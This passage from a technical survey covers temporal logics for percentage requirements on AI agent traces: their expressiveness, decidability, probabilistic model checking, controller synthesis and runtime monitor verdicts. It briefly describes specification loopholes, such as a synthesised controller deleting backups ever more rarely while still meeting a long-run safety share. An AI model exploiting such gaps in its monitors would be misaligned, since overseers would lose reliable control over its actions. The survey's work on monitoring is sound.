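or if no step in I satisfies ψ. Omitting ψ means dividing by all the steps in I, and omitting I means counting from the current step onwards without end. The requirement about approvals becomes Q(approved ∣ risky) ≥ 0.95.

In the 20-step example, the implication "risky → safe" holds in 85% of all steps, while Q(safe ∣ risky) considers only the risky steps, 50% of which are safe. By definition, an agent that takes no risky steps also passes. A specifier who wants at least one risky step, for example to make a test informative, must add F risky.

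Over an unbounded interval, the share may never settle, so the definition uses the lim inf for lower bounds and the lim sup, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, for upper bounds. "More than 10%" and "less than 90%" can both be false of the same trace if the agent alternates between safe and unsafe phases that lengthen so quickly that the running share keeps falling below 10% and rising above 90%. Tomita and colleagues also define an alternative in which the bound must hold at every moment from some point on. An agent whose safe share climbs towards 80% without ever reaching it meets "at least 80%" under the lim inf definition but fails under the alternative.

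This operator covers more of the six readings than any other in this section. Placing G in front of a bounded Q gives the window reading. The logic also has an operator P for probabilities, so P≥0.99[Q^0..19(safe) ≥ 0.8] requires that, with probability at least 99%, at least 80% of the first 20 steps are safe. Q can also count episodes if a log joins them end to end, with the label start on each first step and an end marker after each last step. Q(safe U end ∣ start) ≥ 0.99 then requires at least 99% of the episodes to contain no unsafe step.

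### Counting logics

Formulas can also constrain counts arithmetically, without a separate operator for shares. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) attaches a constraint C to the "until" operator. φ U[C] ψ holds if ψ holds at some step, φ holds at every earlier step, and the counts over those earlier steps satisfy C. A constraint compares a weighted sum of counts, such as 2·#φ + 3·#χ, with a constant, and constraints can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". F[C] ψ abbreviates true U[C] ψ. For example, G(task → F[#error ≤ 3] answer) requires an agent to answer every task after at most three errors.

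In the original logic, all coefficients are positive, so the sums can only grow. Once a sum exceeds the largest constant in the formula, its exact value no longer matters, and for this reason every formula has an equivalent in LTL. The gain is in length. The requirement of the previous section that at most 5 of any 100 consecutive steps be unsafe fits on one line:

G F[#true = 100 ∧ #unsafe ≤ 5] true.

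Laroussinie and colleagues prove that some properties require longer formulas in LTL than in Counting LTL. To state that somewhere in the trace event a occurs k times without any b in between, an LTL formula needs at least k − 1 nested "until" operators, while a Counting LTL formula only needs to include the number k.

Expressing a ratio requires subtracting counts. "At least 80% of the steps are safe" is equivalent to 5·#safe − 4·#true ≥ 0, and more generally #φ/#ψ ≥ n/m is equivalent to m·#φ − n·#ψ ≥ 0. With negative coefficients, the logic can therefore express every ratio, including conditional ones, and many other properties, such as "the agent never has more than three unreviewed edits" (#edit − #review ≤ 3). However, negative coefficients also make satisfiability undecidable. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) shows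 that frequency until is a special case, since φ U^(n/m) ψ means the same as F[m·#φ − n·#true ≥ 0] ψ. Writing (¬report) U[20·#safe − 19·#true ≥ 0] report also removes the weakness of safe U^0.95 report, because it counts only up to the first report.

Decker and colleagues picture the inequality as an account balance. Every step subtracts n, and every step at which φ holds also adds m. At 80%, a safe step therefore adds a net 1 to the balance and an unsafe step subtracts 4. The balance of the 20-step trace falls to −1 after step 4 and to −2 after step 13, and it ends at 5. Their own logic also lets a formula mark the step where counting begins. In x.G(5·#x(safe) ≥ 4·#x(true)), the variable x marks the first step, and #x counts from that step through the current one. The formula expresses exactly the prefix reading, without a start label or an end marker.

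*Counting CTL*, by Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2012), applies the same constraints to a model with many possible runs. Its formulas combine each temporal operator with E ("on some run") or A ("on every run"). For example, EF[100·#error − #true < 0] done holds if some run reaches "done" with an error rate below 1%. The paper uses AG[#send − #receive < 0] false to forbid a system from receiving more messages than it has sent. Because "false" never holds, no run may ever meet the constraint in brackets. Changing that constraint to 5·#safe − 4·#true < 0 gives the prefix reading for every run of an agent model.

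*Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (Madnani, Krishna and Pandya, 2015) adds counts to a logic whose traces carry timestamps, which allows limits per hour or per minute. Its counting operator, written here as C^I(φ) ≥ n, holds if φ holds at n or more recorded events within the time interval I from now. With times in seconds, G(C^0..3600(delete) < 4) limits an agent to three deletions in an hour. A second operator adds both a time limit and a count to "until". Both operators compare counts with constants, so they can express a percentage per hour only if the number of steps in an hour is known. For example, if each interval has exactly 100 steps, "fewer than 6 unsafe steps" means that at least 95% of steps must be safe.

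### Averaging LTL

All of these formulas are either true or false. In *Averaging in LTL*, Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel (2014) give every formula a value between 0 and 1 instead. An atomic proposition may have any value in that range, "and" takes the minimum of two values and "or" the maximum. G φ has the lowest value that φ takes along the trace (strictly, the infimum). Two new operators compute averages:

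- G̃ φ is the lim inf of the average value of φ over the first n steps.
- φ Ũ ψ takes, for each later step, the smaller of two numbers, the value of ψ at that step and the average of φ over all the steps before it. Its value is the supremum of these minima, or the value of ψ at the first step if that is higher.

Suppose a classifier gives three steps safety scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0, and an end marker follows. The value of safe Ũ end is the average score, about 0.87, while the value of the ordinary safe U end is the lowest score, 0.7. Neither formula contains a threshold, so one can compare two agents even when both meet, or both miss, a required 80%.

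Comparing the value of c Ũ b with a threshold can give a different verdict from frequency until at the same ratio, because the value is a supremum, which may not be reached at any step. On the trace a b c b c b c …, the share of c before each b is 0, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, which approaches 1/2 from below. Bouyer and colleagues compute the value of c Ũ b as 1/2, but the frequency formula c U^1/2 b is false because the share never reaches 1/2.

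Some logics assign values between 0 and 1 that don't measure shares. In *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014), a formula loses value the longer the trace takes to satisfy it, so a value of 0.8 can mean that a report came late.

### The 20-step example in each logic

The example trace has 20 real steps, each labelled `step`. Steps 4, 12 and 13 are unsafe, and the required share of safe steps is 80%. Most of the operators do not count the current step, so the trace also has a step 21, labelled only `end`. For logics that require an infinite trace, unlabelled idle steps follow step 21 forever.

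| Operator | Formula | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency until | safe U^0.8 end | Finished trace | True: 17/20 |
| Frequency until, negated | ¬(unsafe U^0.21 ¬start) | Every prefix | False: 1/4 unsafe after step 4 |
| Past majority | G PM safe | Every prefix, at 50% | True: never below 75% |
| Past majority, any ratio | G PM^0.8 safe | Every prefix | False: 3/4 safe after step 4 |
| Frequency globally | G^0.8 safe | Long run | True if the 20 steps repeat for ever: 85% |
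| Conditional frequency | Q(safe ∣ step) ≥ 0.8 | Finished trace | True: 17/20 |
| Conditional frequency | G(X^4 step → Q^0..4(safe) ≥ 0.8) | Every window of 5 | False: 3/5 from step 9 |
| Counting LTL | G(X^4 step → F[#true = 5 ∧ #safe ≥ 4] true) | Every window of 5 | False: 3 safe from step 9 |
| Counting LTL with subtraction | F[5·#safe − 4·#true ≥ 0] end | Finished trace | True: 85 − 80 = 5 |
| Counting LTL with subtraction | G[5·#safe − 4·#step < 0] false | Every prefix | False: 15 − 16 = −1 after step 4 |
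| Metric counting, one step per second | G(C^0..4(unsafe) < 2) | Every window of 5 | False: steps 12 and 13 |
| Averaging until | safe Ũ end | Finished trace | Value 0.85 |

The ratio of 0.21 in the second row corrects for the strict inequality. In a trace of at most 20 steps, an unsafe share above 20% is always above 21% too. The condition X^4 step restricts the test to windows that lie wholly inside the episode. The label end must also hold only once. If every idle step after the episode carried it and counted as safe, the safe share would climb towards 100%, and safe U^0.8 end would be true of every trace.

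For agents, conditional frequency and counting with subtraction seem the most useful of these operators because they let the specifier choose the denominator. The table below lists the readings that each operator can express without spelling out every case.

| Operator | Traces | Counts over | Ratio | Conditional? | Nesting | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency until | Infinite | Future | Any | No | Free | Finished trace, prefix |
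| Past majority | Finite | Past | 1/2 | No | Free | Finished trace, prefix |
| Most frequent letter | Finite | Past | None (compares letters) | No | Letters only | None at 80% |
| Frequency globally | Infinite | Future | Any | No | Free | Long run |
| Conditional frequency | Infinite | Future | Any | Yes | Free | Finished trace, window, long run, episodes, probability |
| Counting LTL | Infinite | Future | None (fixed counts) | No | Free | Window |
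| Counting LTL with subtraction | Infinite | Future | Any | Yes | Free | Finished trace, prefix, window |
| Metric counting | Finite, timed | Future | None (fixed counts) | No | Free | Window, if its number of steps is known |
| Averaging LTL | Infinite | Future | None (the value is the share) | No | Free, but "not" only before propositions | Finished trace, long run |

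## What can be proved about a frequency requirement before the agent runs?

What can be proved depends mostly on the kind of share a requirement concerns. If it concerns a long-run share, a program can compute the probability that a probabilistic model of the agent meets the requirement, using about as much computation as for ordinary LTL. Shares counted over finite stretches, such as all the steps before a report, are much harder to handle. If a logic allows these shares to be combined freely, no program can decide in every case whether a set of requirements is consistent.

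A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one trace meets it, and requirements are consistent if a single trace can meet them all. Suppose one team requires that, at every moment, at least 95% of an agent's steps so far have been safe, and another requires the agent to request administrator rights within its first ten steps. If the monitor counts that request as unsafe, no trace can meet both requirements, because the prefix reading at 95% rules out any unsafe step among the first 19. A satisfiability checker would find this contradiction before anyone built the agent. It would also find redundant requirements, since φ guarantees ψ if no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ.

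*Model checking* tests a design, usually a finite graph whose nodes are the system's states and whose arrows are the possible moves between them. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn define the problem as deciding whether some trace of the graph satisfies a formula. To verify a requirement, one therefore looks for a trace that satisfies its negation, and any such trace is a counterexample.

Programs can answer both questions for LTL, but for many frequency logics both are *undecidable*, which means no program can answer correctly for every input in finite time.

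### How "at least half" forces exact counts

In the previous section, three shares of at least a third each forced equal counts. Two disjoint sets of letters that each fill at least half of a stretch also have equal counts, because each must fill exactly half. Equal counts are enough to simulate a computer.

That computer is a *two-counter machine*, also called a Minsky machine. It has two counters, A and B, each holding a whole number that is zero or more. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it or tests whether it is zero, and the machine then goes to another instruction. A classic result is that no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches its final instruction.

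*Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* shows how to write a run of the machine as a trace. In simplified form, the letters a and b record the values of the counters before an instruction, and a′ and b′ record the values after it. If A is 2, B is 0 and the instruction adds 1 to B, the trace contains the block

a a add_B a′ a′ b′.

The formula must ensure that A has not changed and that B has grown by exactly 1. It does so by treating add_B as if it were another b and imposing four conditions on the block:

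- a, b and add_B fill at least half of it;
- a′ and b′ fill at least half of it;
- a and b′ fill at least half of it;
- a′, b and add_B fill at least half of it.

The sets in the first two conditions are disjoint and cover the block, so each fills exactly half of it, and the same is true of the last two. In the example, each set has three of the six letters. Comparing the second condition with the third gives equal numbers of a and a′, and comparing the first with the third gives as many b′ as b and add_B together. An instruction that subtracts 1 from B counts as a b′ instead, so the new value is smaller by 1.

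Similar conditions ensure that each block starts with the values that the previous one ended with. Ordinary LTL formulas fix the order of the letters, make each instruction follow a permitted one, forbid any b′ between a zero test on B and the next block, and require the final instruction to occur. The whole formula has a satisfying trace exactly when the machine reaches that instruction, so a program that decided satisfiability would also decide whether the machine reaches it, which is undecidable.

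### A flawed proof of a true theorem

Bollig and colleagues stated this theorem when they introduced frequency until in 2012. The theorem is true and their overall plan for proving it was sound, but the proof itself was wrong. Paul Gastin noticed the mistake.

The gap in the 2012 proof came from the weakness of frequency until described in the previous section. The operator only requires the share to be right before *some* later step at which the second formula holds. Suppose a formula is meant to compare counts up to the end of the current block, and a separator marks that end. The condition can fail at that separator and still hold at a later one. The proof did not rule this out, so a trace could satisfy the formula without recording a correct run of the machine.

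The corrected proof counts from each block to a point that occurs only once, such as the last separator in the trace. The last block must then be balanced. The last two blocks together must also be balanced, so subtracting the last block shows that the one before it is balanced too. Repeating this for each earlier block shows that every block is balanced. The separators would upset the counts if nothing balanced them, so the real construction uses three kinds of separator, two of which alternate.

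The repair took eight years to publish. Bouyer and colleagues briefly discussed the problem in their 2014 paper on averaging and said the proof could be patched. No correction had appeared when Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn wrote their paper in 2020, so they presented their result partly as a valid replacement. The erratum appeared later that year and cites them.

### "Eventually" and "most" are already too much

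Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also proved that removing "next" and "until", which the construction above uses heavily, does not restore decidability. "Eventually" and past majority are enough for undecidability, even with the ratio fixed at one half.

Their proof starts from an operator Half φ, which holds when φ held at exactly half of the earlier steps. It is an abbreviation for PM φ ∧ PM ¬φ. They then recover a little of what "next" can do. Let every step be either white or a shadow, let the first be white, and require

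G(white ↔ Half white).

The second step has one earlier step, and half of one is not a whole number, so Half white is false and the step is a shadow. The third step has two earlier steps, one of them white, so it is white. The trace continues to alternate between white steps and shadows, although no operator in the formula refers to the next step.

The white steps record the run of a two-counter machine, and each shadow carries a copy of the letters on the white step before it. (Another formula with Half enforces the copying.) The copies make it possible to compare any two letters. To test whether α and β have occurred equally often on white steps, the formula uses

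Half((white ∧ α) ∨ (shadow ∧ ¬copy of β)).

At a white step with 2k earlier steps, k of them are shadows. The condition inside Half held at #α white steps and k − #β shadows, which is k + #α − #β steps in total. This total equals k, half of the earlier steps, exactly when #α = #β. If α is "add 1 to A" and β is "subtract 1 from A", the formula tests whether counter A is zero.

The same result holds for the most-frequent-letter operator, by a similar proof, and for first-order logic with the majority quantifier M, even if each formula may use only two variables. Model checking is no easier than satisfiability in any of the temporal logics, because a small graph can produce every possible trace over a given set of letters. Checking whether some trace of that graph satisfies a formula is therefore the same as checking whether the formula is satisfiable.

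Some specifications with percentages are still easy to analyse. One line of arithmetic was enough to show the contradiction about administrator rights. For finite traces, a program can list all traces in order of length and evaluate the formula on each, so it will eventually find a satisfying trace if there is one. But if the requirements contradict each other, the search never ends, so it can't confirm the contradiction that the specifier wanted to detect.

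Limiting episode length removes the problem in principle. If the software stops every episode after 25 steps and the set of propositions is finite, there are finitely many traces and the search must end. Their number can still be enormous, so a practical checker would use a constraint solver for the search.

### Restrictions that restore an answer

For traces of unlimited length, the specifier has to accept some restriction. Bollig and colleagues showed in 2012 that satisfiability is decidable if formulas nest the frequency until operator only in restricted ways. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn looked at two other restrictions.

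One option is to drop "eventually", "always" and "until" and keep only "next" with the percentage operators. A formula with d nested "next" operators depends only on the first d + 1 steps, so a program needs to consider only short traces. However, this logic can express very little about an agent's run.

The other restriction is more useful. It allows all of LTL, but a percentage may appear only in the form F(ψ ∧ P≥80% φ), where 80% can be replaced by any percentage and ≥ by another comparison. This formula means that at some step ψ holds and φ held at 80% or more of the earlier steps. Both φ and ψ must be plain LTL, and the percentage may not be negated.

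The decision procedure uses a *Parikh automaton*, a finite automaton with a list of linear inequalities about how often each letter occurs in the whole trace. The inequalities cannot refer to part of a trace, so the procedure adds labels. It marks one step as the place where the percentage must hold, labels every earlier step b, and adds the label s to the earlier steps where φ holds. The 80% requirement then becomes 100·#s ≥ 80·#b over the whole trace. Each percentage in the formula gets its own labels and inequality, and a known algorithm checks whether the automaton accepts any trace.

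A requirement on the finished trace can be written in this restricted form as F(end ∧ P≥80% safe). The prefix reading, G P≥80% safe, cannot, because the form does not allow "always" before a percentage. But its violation can be written as F P<80% safe, and a model checker looks for violations, so a program can decide whether a finite design has any trace that breaks the prefix reading. Checking a design against one such requirement is much easier than checking whether several are consistent, which the restricted form does not cover.

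Long-run shares cause fewer decidability problems. Forejt and Krčál report that Tomita and colleagues, in a later paper than the one on conditional frequency, proved that satisfiability and model checking are both decidable for a logic with long-run averages. A long-run share places no exact constraint on any finite stretch, so a formula cannot use it to encode a counter.

#### Models without nested loops

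One can also restrict the design instead of the logic. Decker and colleagues studied *flat* models, in which each state lies on at most one simple loop. A run may go round a loop any number of times but cannot return after leaving it. The route through the graph and the number of times round each loop therefore fully describe a run.

Take an agent that first repeats a research routine of four steps, all safe, and then repeats an editing routine of three steps, two of them safe. If it goes through the research routine x times and the editing routine y times, a requirement of 80% over the finished trace becomes

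5·(4x + 2y) ≥ 4·(4x + 3y),

which simplifies to y ≤ 2x. The design can break the requirement, for example with one round of research and three of editing, where 10 of 13 steps (77%) are safe. The designer could fix it by limiting editing to two rounds for each round of research.

Inequalities of this kind belong to *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but no multiplication of one variable by another. A program can decide whether any statement in this theory is true. Decker and colleagues translate model checking for their richest counting logic into an extension of the theory that is also decidable.

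The table compares the complexity of model checking on general finite models and on flat ones. Its complexity classes, in increasing order, are NP, PSPACE, exponential time and nondeterministic exponential time.

| Logic | Any finite model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| LTL with frequency until | Undecidable | Nondeterministic exponential time |
| Branching-time logic with frequency until | Exponential time | Exponential time |
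| LTL with general counting | Undecidable | Decidable, exact cost open |

Branching-time logic with frequency until is decidable on every finite model. Each frequency operator directly follows "on some run" or "on every run", so a formula cannot impose two frequency conditions on the same run. Checking one condition takes only one counter, while simulating a two-counter machine requires several conditions on the same run.

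Most agents are not flat. An agent that can search, edit, go back to searching and edit again has loops that share a state. *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic* (Decker and Pirogov, 2019) approximates such systems with flat models. The method considers only runs that follow a limited sequence of paths and loops, and it translates the question into arithmetic constraints for the constraint solver Z3. The user sets the limit and can raise it if the solver finds nothing.

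Each sequence covers infinitely many runs, because every loop except the last can repeat any number of times before the run moves on, and the last repeats forever. This is an advantage over the usual form of bounded model checking, which checks only prefixes up to a fixed length. Any violation the method finds is real, but the method is incomplete for systems that are not flat, so a more complicated run may break the requirement even if no violation is found. For an agent design, I expect the method to be useful mainly for finding bugs.

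### Computing the probability in a Markov chain

A design can also state how likely each move is. If the design is a Markov chain, it determines the probability that a run satisfies the formula. For the logic with the long-run operator G^p, Forejt and Krčál give a surprisingly simple algorithm for computing this probability.

The analysis relies on the chain's *bottom components*. A bottom component is a set of states that the chain cannot leave once it has entered, and in which every state can reach every other. With probability 1, a run eventually enters one of them and then visits each of its states infinitely often. The finitely many steps before that don't affect the long-run share, so it depends only on the bottom component.

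The algorithm begins by computing, for each state t in a bottom component, the long-run share x_t of steps that the chain spends in t after entering the component. It then removes the frequency operators from the formula one at a time:

1. Choose a subformula G^p φ in which φ is plain LTL, starting from the innermost ones.
2. For every state t in a bottom component, compute the probability Pr_t(φ) that a run starting in t satisfies φ. Standard tools for LTL can do this.
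3. For each bottom component, add up x_t · Pr_t(φ) over its states. If the sum is at least p, give all states in the component a new label α.
4. Replace G^p φ in the formula by F α, which means that the run eventually enters a component with that label.

When no frequency operator is left, the formula is plain LTL, and standard tools compute its probability.

The sum in step 3 is the expected share of steps at which φ holds. The proof must show that almost every run has exactly this share. The basic law of large numbers is not enough, because it requires independent events, and the truth of a temporal formula at one step is not independent of its truth at other steps. For example, if F alarm holds at step 50, it must also hold at step 10. Forejt and Krčál instead use a version of the law for events whose correlation fades quickly with distance. It applies because the truth of φ at a given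 step is very likely to be settled within a limited number of further steps.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, the same as the bound for LTL. This scaling is often acceptable because requirements are usually short and models are often large.

### A two-state agent

Each step of an example agent is either safe or unsafe. After a safe step, the next one is unsafe with probability 0.04. After an unsafe step, the next one is safe with probability 0.8. The requirement is G^0.95 safe.

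Each state can reach the other, so the two states form a single bottom component. Let x be the long-run share of safe steps. In the long run the chain moves from safe to unsafe as often as it moves back, so 0.04·x = 0.8·(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8/0.84, or 95.2%. In step 2 of the algorithm, "safe" has probability 1 from the safe state and 0 from the unsafe state, so the sum in step 3 is also 95.2%. Both states get the label α, so the formula F α holds with probability 1.

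If the probability of recovery is only 0.7, the share is 0.7/0.74, or 94.6%. Neither state gets the label, and the probability that the agent meets the requirement is 0. That probability changes from 0 to 1 at a recovery probability of 0.76. Within a single bottom component it is always either 0 or 1, because almost every run has the same long-run share.

Short episodes behave differently. Suppose each episode has 20 steps and starts with a safe one. At least 95% of an episode's steps are safe if at most one is unsafe. We can calculate the probability of this by multiplying the probabilities of the moves in each possible episode with at most one unsafe step, then adding the results.

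| | Recovery 0.8 | Recovery 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of safe steps | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Probability that the long-run share is at least 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that at least 95% of a 20-step episode is safe | 77% | 73% |

The two agents are almost equally good over 20 steps, although one is certain to meet the long-run requirement and the other is certain to break it. Nearly a quarter of the better agent's episodes fall short of 95%. A long-run proof is therefore unsuitable for an agent with short tasks, and one should compute the episode probability instead. The probabilistic logic of Tomita and colleagues can express requirements on this probability, and they gave an algorithm for formulas with bounded intervals.

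The algorithm can also handle temporal conditions inside the frequency operator. The formula "unsafe → X safe" holds with probability 1 from the safe state and 0.8 from the unsafe one, so the sum is 0.952 + 0.048 · 0.8, or about 99.0%. The agent would meet a requirement that it recover from unsafe steps "in 99% of steps", even though it fails to recover immediately from one unsafe step in five. As with the unanswered emails in the previous section, the denominator includes the steps at which there was nothing to recover from.

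Probabilities between 0 and 1 appear when there is more than one bottom component. Suppose an agent settles into the better pattern with probability 0.9 or the worse one with probability 0.1, and never switches. It satisfies G^0.95 safe with probability 0.9. Its expected long-run share of safe steps is 95.2%, so it would meet a 95% requirement on the average, even though one run in ten has a long-run share below 95%.

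These figures are exact for the chain, but the chain only describes the agent, and someone must estimate its probabilities from recorded traces. A log of 1,000 steps from the better agent would contain about 48 unsafe ones. An estimate of 0.8 from 48 steps has a standard error of about 0.06, which is too large to show that the true value is above 0.76. The result "probability 1" may therefore be weak evidence about the real agent.

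### When a controller makes choices

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state, a controller chooses one of the available actions, which determines the probabilities of the possible next states. For an agent, the controller could be a program that decides which tools to offer the language model or when to pause for a review. *Controller synthesis* finds a controller that maximizes the probability of satisfying a formula, and computes that probability.

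For LTL, a controller with a fixed amount of memory can always achieve the best result. Forejt and Krčál show that this fails for frequency requirements. Their example is the network service from the previous section, which must stop for maintenance infinitely often and yet answer queries at the next step with frequency 1:

G F maintenance ∧ G^1(query → X reply).

A query that arrives just before maintenance goes unanswered. A controller with fixed memory that keeps returning to maintenance does so at some regular rate, so the share of failed steps stays above zero. If it stops doing maintenance, it breaks the first half of the formula. The solution is to keep doing maintenance forever but ever more rarely, so that the share of failed steps tends to zero. For example, the controller can do maintenance on visits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on to the state where the choice arises, which amounts to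 10 times in the first 1,000 visits and 20 times in the first million.

This controller must count its visits, which it can't do with any fixed number of states. In practice the count takes little memory. Weakening the requirement slightly, from 1 to 0.95, also avoids the problem here, because maintenance at fixed, sufficiently long intervals then satisfies the formula.

An agent can need infinite memory even when its requirements don't conflict. Forejt and Krčál note that G^1(a U b) can require it. Suppose that an agent can stay in a state labelled a for any number of steps, but that each b is followed by one step with neither label, where a U b is false. The agent must keep producing b, since otherwise a U b would be false in the a state too. It therefore has to wait longer and longer before each b, so that the fraction of steps with neither label approaches zero.

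#### Which synthesis problems are solved

Forejt and Krčál solved the synthesis problem for formulas in which every frequency bound is 1 and negation applies only to atomic propositions. Their controllers alternate between accumulating and reaching phases. In an accumulating phase, the controller acts so that the formulas inside G^1 will hold from every step with probability 1. In a reaching phase, it completes whatever is outstanding, such as the maintenance. The accumulating phases last 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on, so the fraction of time spent in them approaches 1.

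Bounds below 1 need a different method, because φ no longer has to be almost certain at every step of an accumulating phase. Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, allow any bound, provided that "until" does not occur inside "always" or a frequency operator; "eventually" may occur anywhere. In one example, a server learns at start-up whether it will distribute requests or process them. The formula requires a distributor to forward requests and receive confirmation with a frequency of 99%, and a worker to process requests within two steps with a frequency of 85%. The designer can ask for a controller that satisfies this formula with probability at least 0.95.

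The method of Forejt and colleagues follows the usual pattern for LTL. It translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which here also tracks long-run averages, and combines this automaton with the MDP. It then finds regions where the controller can remain forever while reaching every state in them. In each such region, the best achievable probability of meeting the long-run conditions is either 0 or 1, as in the two-state chain. Finally, the method maximises the probability of reaching a region where it is 1. The whole procedure takes doubly exponential time.

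Neither paper has an algorithm for the whole logic, which allows any bound and lets "until" appear anywhere in a formula. Forejt and Krčál wrote in 2015 that they strongly believed the problem to be decidable.

#### What happens at zero frequency

A synthesised controller only has to satisfy the formula, which may permit strange behaviour. Forejt and Krčál describe a variant of the service in which the controller can decline a query. One controller declines at its i-th opportunity with probability 1/2^i. Over an infinite run it declines at most once on average (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1), so the long-run share is unaffected, and a frequency requirement gives no reason to prefer a controller that never declines. Much of the difficulty in their proof lay in finding and removing such pointless behaviour so that they could replace the controller with one that has a simple structure.

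A lost query hardly matters, but G^1 safe would also let a controller keep deleting a company's backups, as long as it did so ever more rarely. If a single action can cause the harm, the specifier should add an ordinary requirement such as G ¬delete_backups. Both solved fragments allow such a requirement, and the synthesis then excludes every controller with a positive probability of deleting the backups in a run that counts as successful.

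### Why one recorded trace is easy to check

Undecidability applies to questions about all possible traces, of any length. A recorded episode is a single finite trace, and Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn point out that a naive algorithm can evaluate a formula on a given trace in polynomial time.

The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each subformula and a column for each step. It starts with the atomic propositions, whose values are recorded in the trace, and then moves to the larger subformulas that contain them. For PM φ, it reads the row for φ from left to right, counts how often φ has been true so far and compares the count with half the number of earlier steps. For F φ, it reads the row from right to left. With 30 subformulas and a trace of 20 steps, the table has 600 entries. The formulas used in the undecidability proofs are no harder to check this way.

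The two-counter machine shows the same contrast. Anyone with a record of a run can replay it and confirm that the machine reached its final instruction, but no program can tell, for every machine still running, whether it will ever get there. Similarly, a monitor can check each episode against a set of requirements that nobody has shown to be consistent. If the requirements contradict each other, every completed episode will fail, whatever the agent does.

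## When can a monitor give a final verdict?

A verdict is final if nothing the agent does later can change it. A requirement on every prefix or every window can fail permanently in the middle of a run. A monitor can never give a final verdict on a requirement about a long-run share, because later steps can always change the result. If the requirement is about a share of the finished trace, the monitor normally has to wait until the agent stops, but it can often decide earlier if it knows the episode's length in advance.

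### Three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues give a monitor three possible outputs. After a finite trace u, the verdict on a formula φ is

- *satisfied* if every continuation of u satisfies φ,
- *violated* if no continuation of u satisfies φ,
- *undecided* otherwise.

A monitor that can report only "satisfied" or "violated" would be misleading. The requirement ¬delete U approve is violated if a deletion comes before any approval, and satisfied if an approval comes before any deletion. Until one of these happens, such a monitor would have to report either a violation that has not occurred or a success that could still be lost.

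Some traces cannot lead to a final verdict, however they continue. Such a trace is called an *ugly prefix*, and a formula is *monitorable* if it has none. For example, "the agent makes a backup infinitely often" is not monitorable, because after any finite trace the agent may keep making backups forever or never make another. Requirements like this are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications used in practice, and 43 of the monitors could output only "undecided".

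Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every *co-safety property*, which is one where any trace that satisfies the property does so at an identifiable point. Some monitorable properties are neither. Bauer and colleagues give an example that, adapted to an agent, becomes ((read ∨ write) U report) ∨ G read. This formula requires the agent to read or write until it reports, or else to only read forever. The monitor can give a final verdict as soon as the agent reports or takes a step that is none of the three. But if the agent only reads or only writes, the monitor returns "undecided" forever, even though only reading satisfies the formula and only writing violates it. An endless series of "undecided" verdicts therefore means that a safety property is satisfied, but this isn't true of every monitorable property.

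For LTL, a program can always compute the verdict. It builds one Büchi automaton for φ and another for ¬φ, then removes from each the states from which it accepts no trace. If the trace so far leads to no remaining state of the first automaton, φ is violated. If it leads to no remaining state of the second, φ is satisfied.

No monitor can give the earliest possible verdict for every frequency formula. Such a monitor would report "violated" before the first step whenever no trace satisfies the formula, so it would also decide satisfiability. Satisfiability is undecidable for frequency until and past majority. The two teams described earlier required 95% safe steps at every moment and a request for administrator rights within ten steps, which can't both be met. An ideal monitor for both requirements would report a violation before the agent did anything, but two separate monitors would stay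 undecided until the agent made the request or completed step 10 without making it. For a single proportion, however, a monitor can find the earliest verdict with simple arithmetic.

### Verdicts for each reading

Good, bad and ugly prefixes are defined for any set of infinite traces, so we can use them to classify each reading of a percentage requirement, even those that LTL cannot express. For finite episodes, the definitions must also allow for the agent stopping.

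Under the prefix reading, the requirement is a safety property, so a violation is final as soon as the share of safe steps so far drops below the required level. If the episode's length is unknown, a monitor can give a final verdict of "satisfied" only when the episode ends, because enough unsafe steps in a row would bring any share below that level.

The window reading is also a safety property, though short episodes can delay the verdict. Suppose at least 80% of every five consecutive steps must be safe, and the first two steps are unsafe. If the episode is guaranteed to last at least five steps, the monitor can report a final violation at step 2. But an episode that ends after four steps contains no five-step window and passes by default, so without that guarantee the monitor must wait until step 5 to report a violation.

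If a requirement sets a minimum share of safe steps over the whole trace, such as 80%, and the trace's length is unknown, no verdict is final before the end. Enough further safe steps would lift the share above 80%, and enough unsafe ones would push it below. A final verdict can come earlier if the formula stops counting at a particular event. For example, "satisfied" becomes final for safe U^0.95 report once a report occurs and at least 95% of the steps before it were safe. Unless only the first report counts, "violated" is never final during the run, because a later report may still meet the ratio.

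A monitor can never give a final verdict on a requirement about the long-run share of safe steps. If the required share is above 0 and below 1, any finite trace satisfies the requirement when followed only by safe steps and violates it when followed only by unsafe steps, so every finite trace is an ugly prefix. The same argument applies to G^1 safe, which requires 100% of steps to be safe in the long run. A monitor can never report a violation of G^1 safe, however many unsafe steps it sees, even though the first unsafe step already violates "every step is safe".

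A monitor can treat the share of good episodes like the share of safe steps, but it cannot determine a probability with certainty from any set of recorded traces.

### A known length restores verdicts

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define good and bad prefixes relative to a particular system and prove that further observations never change a definite verdict. Facts about the system, such as the length of an episode, can rule out continuations and so make more verdicts final.

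Suppose an episode will have exactly 20 steps, of which at least 80% must be safe. The agent then needs 16 safe steps and may take at most four unsafe ones. The monitor can give a final verdict of "violated" at the fifth unsafe step or "satisfied" at the sixteenth safe step. In our example, steps 4, 12 and 13 are unsafe, so the sixteenth safe step is step 19, and the verdict is "satisfied" whatever happens at step 20.

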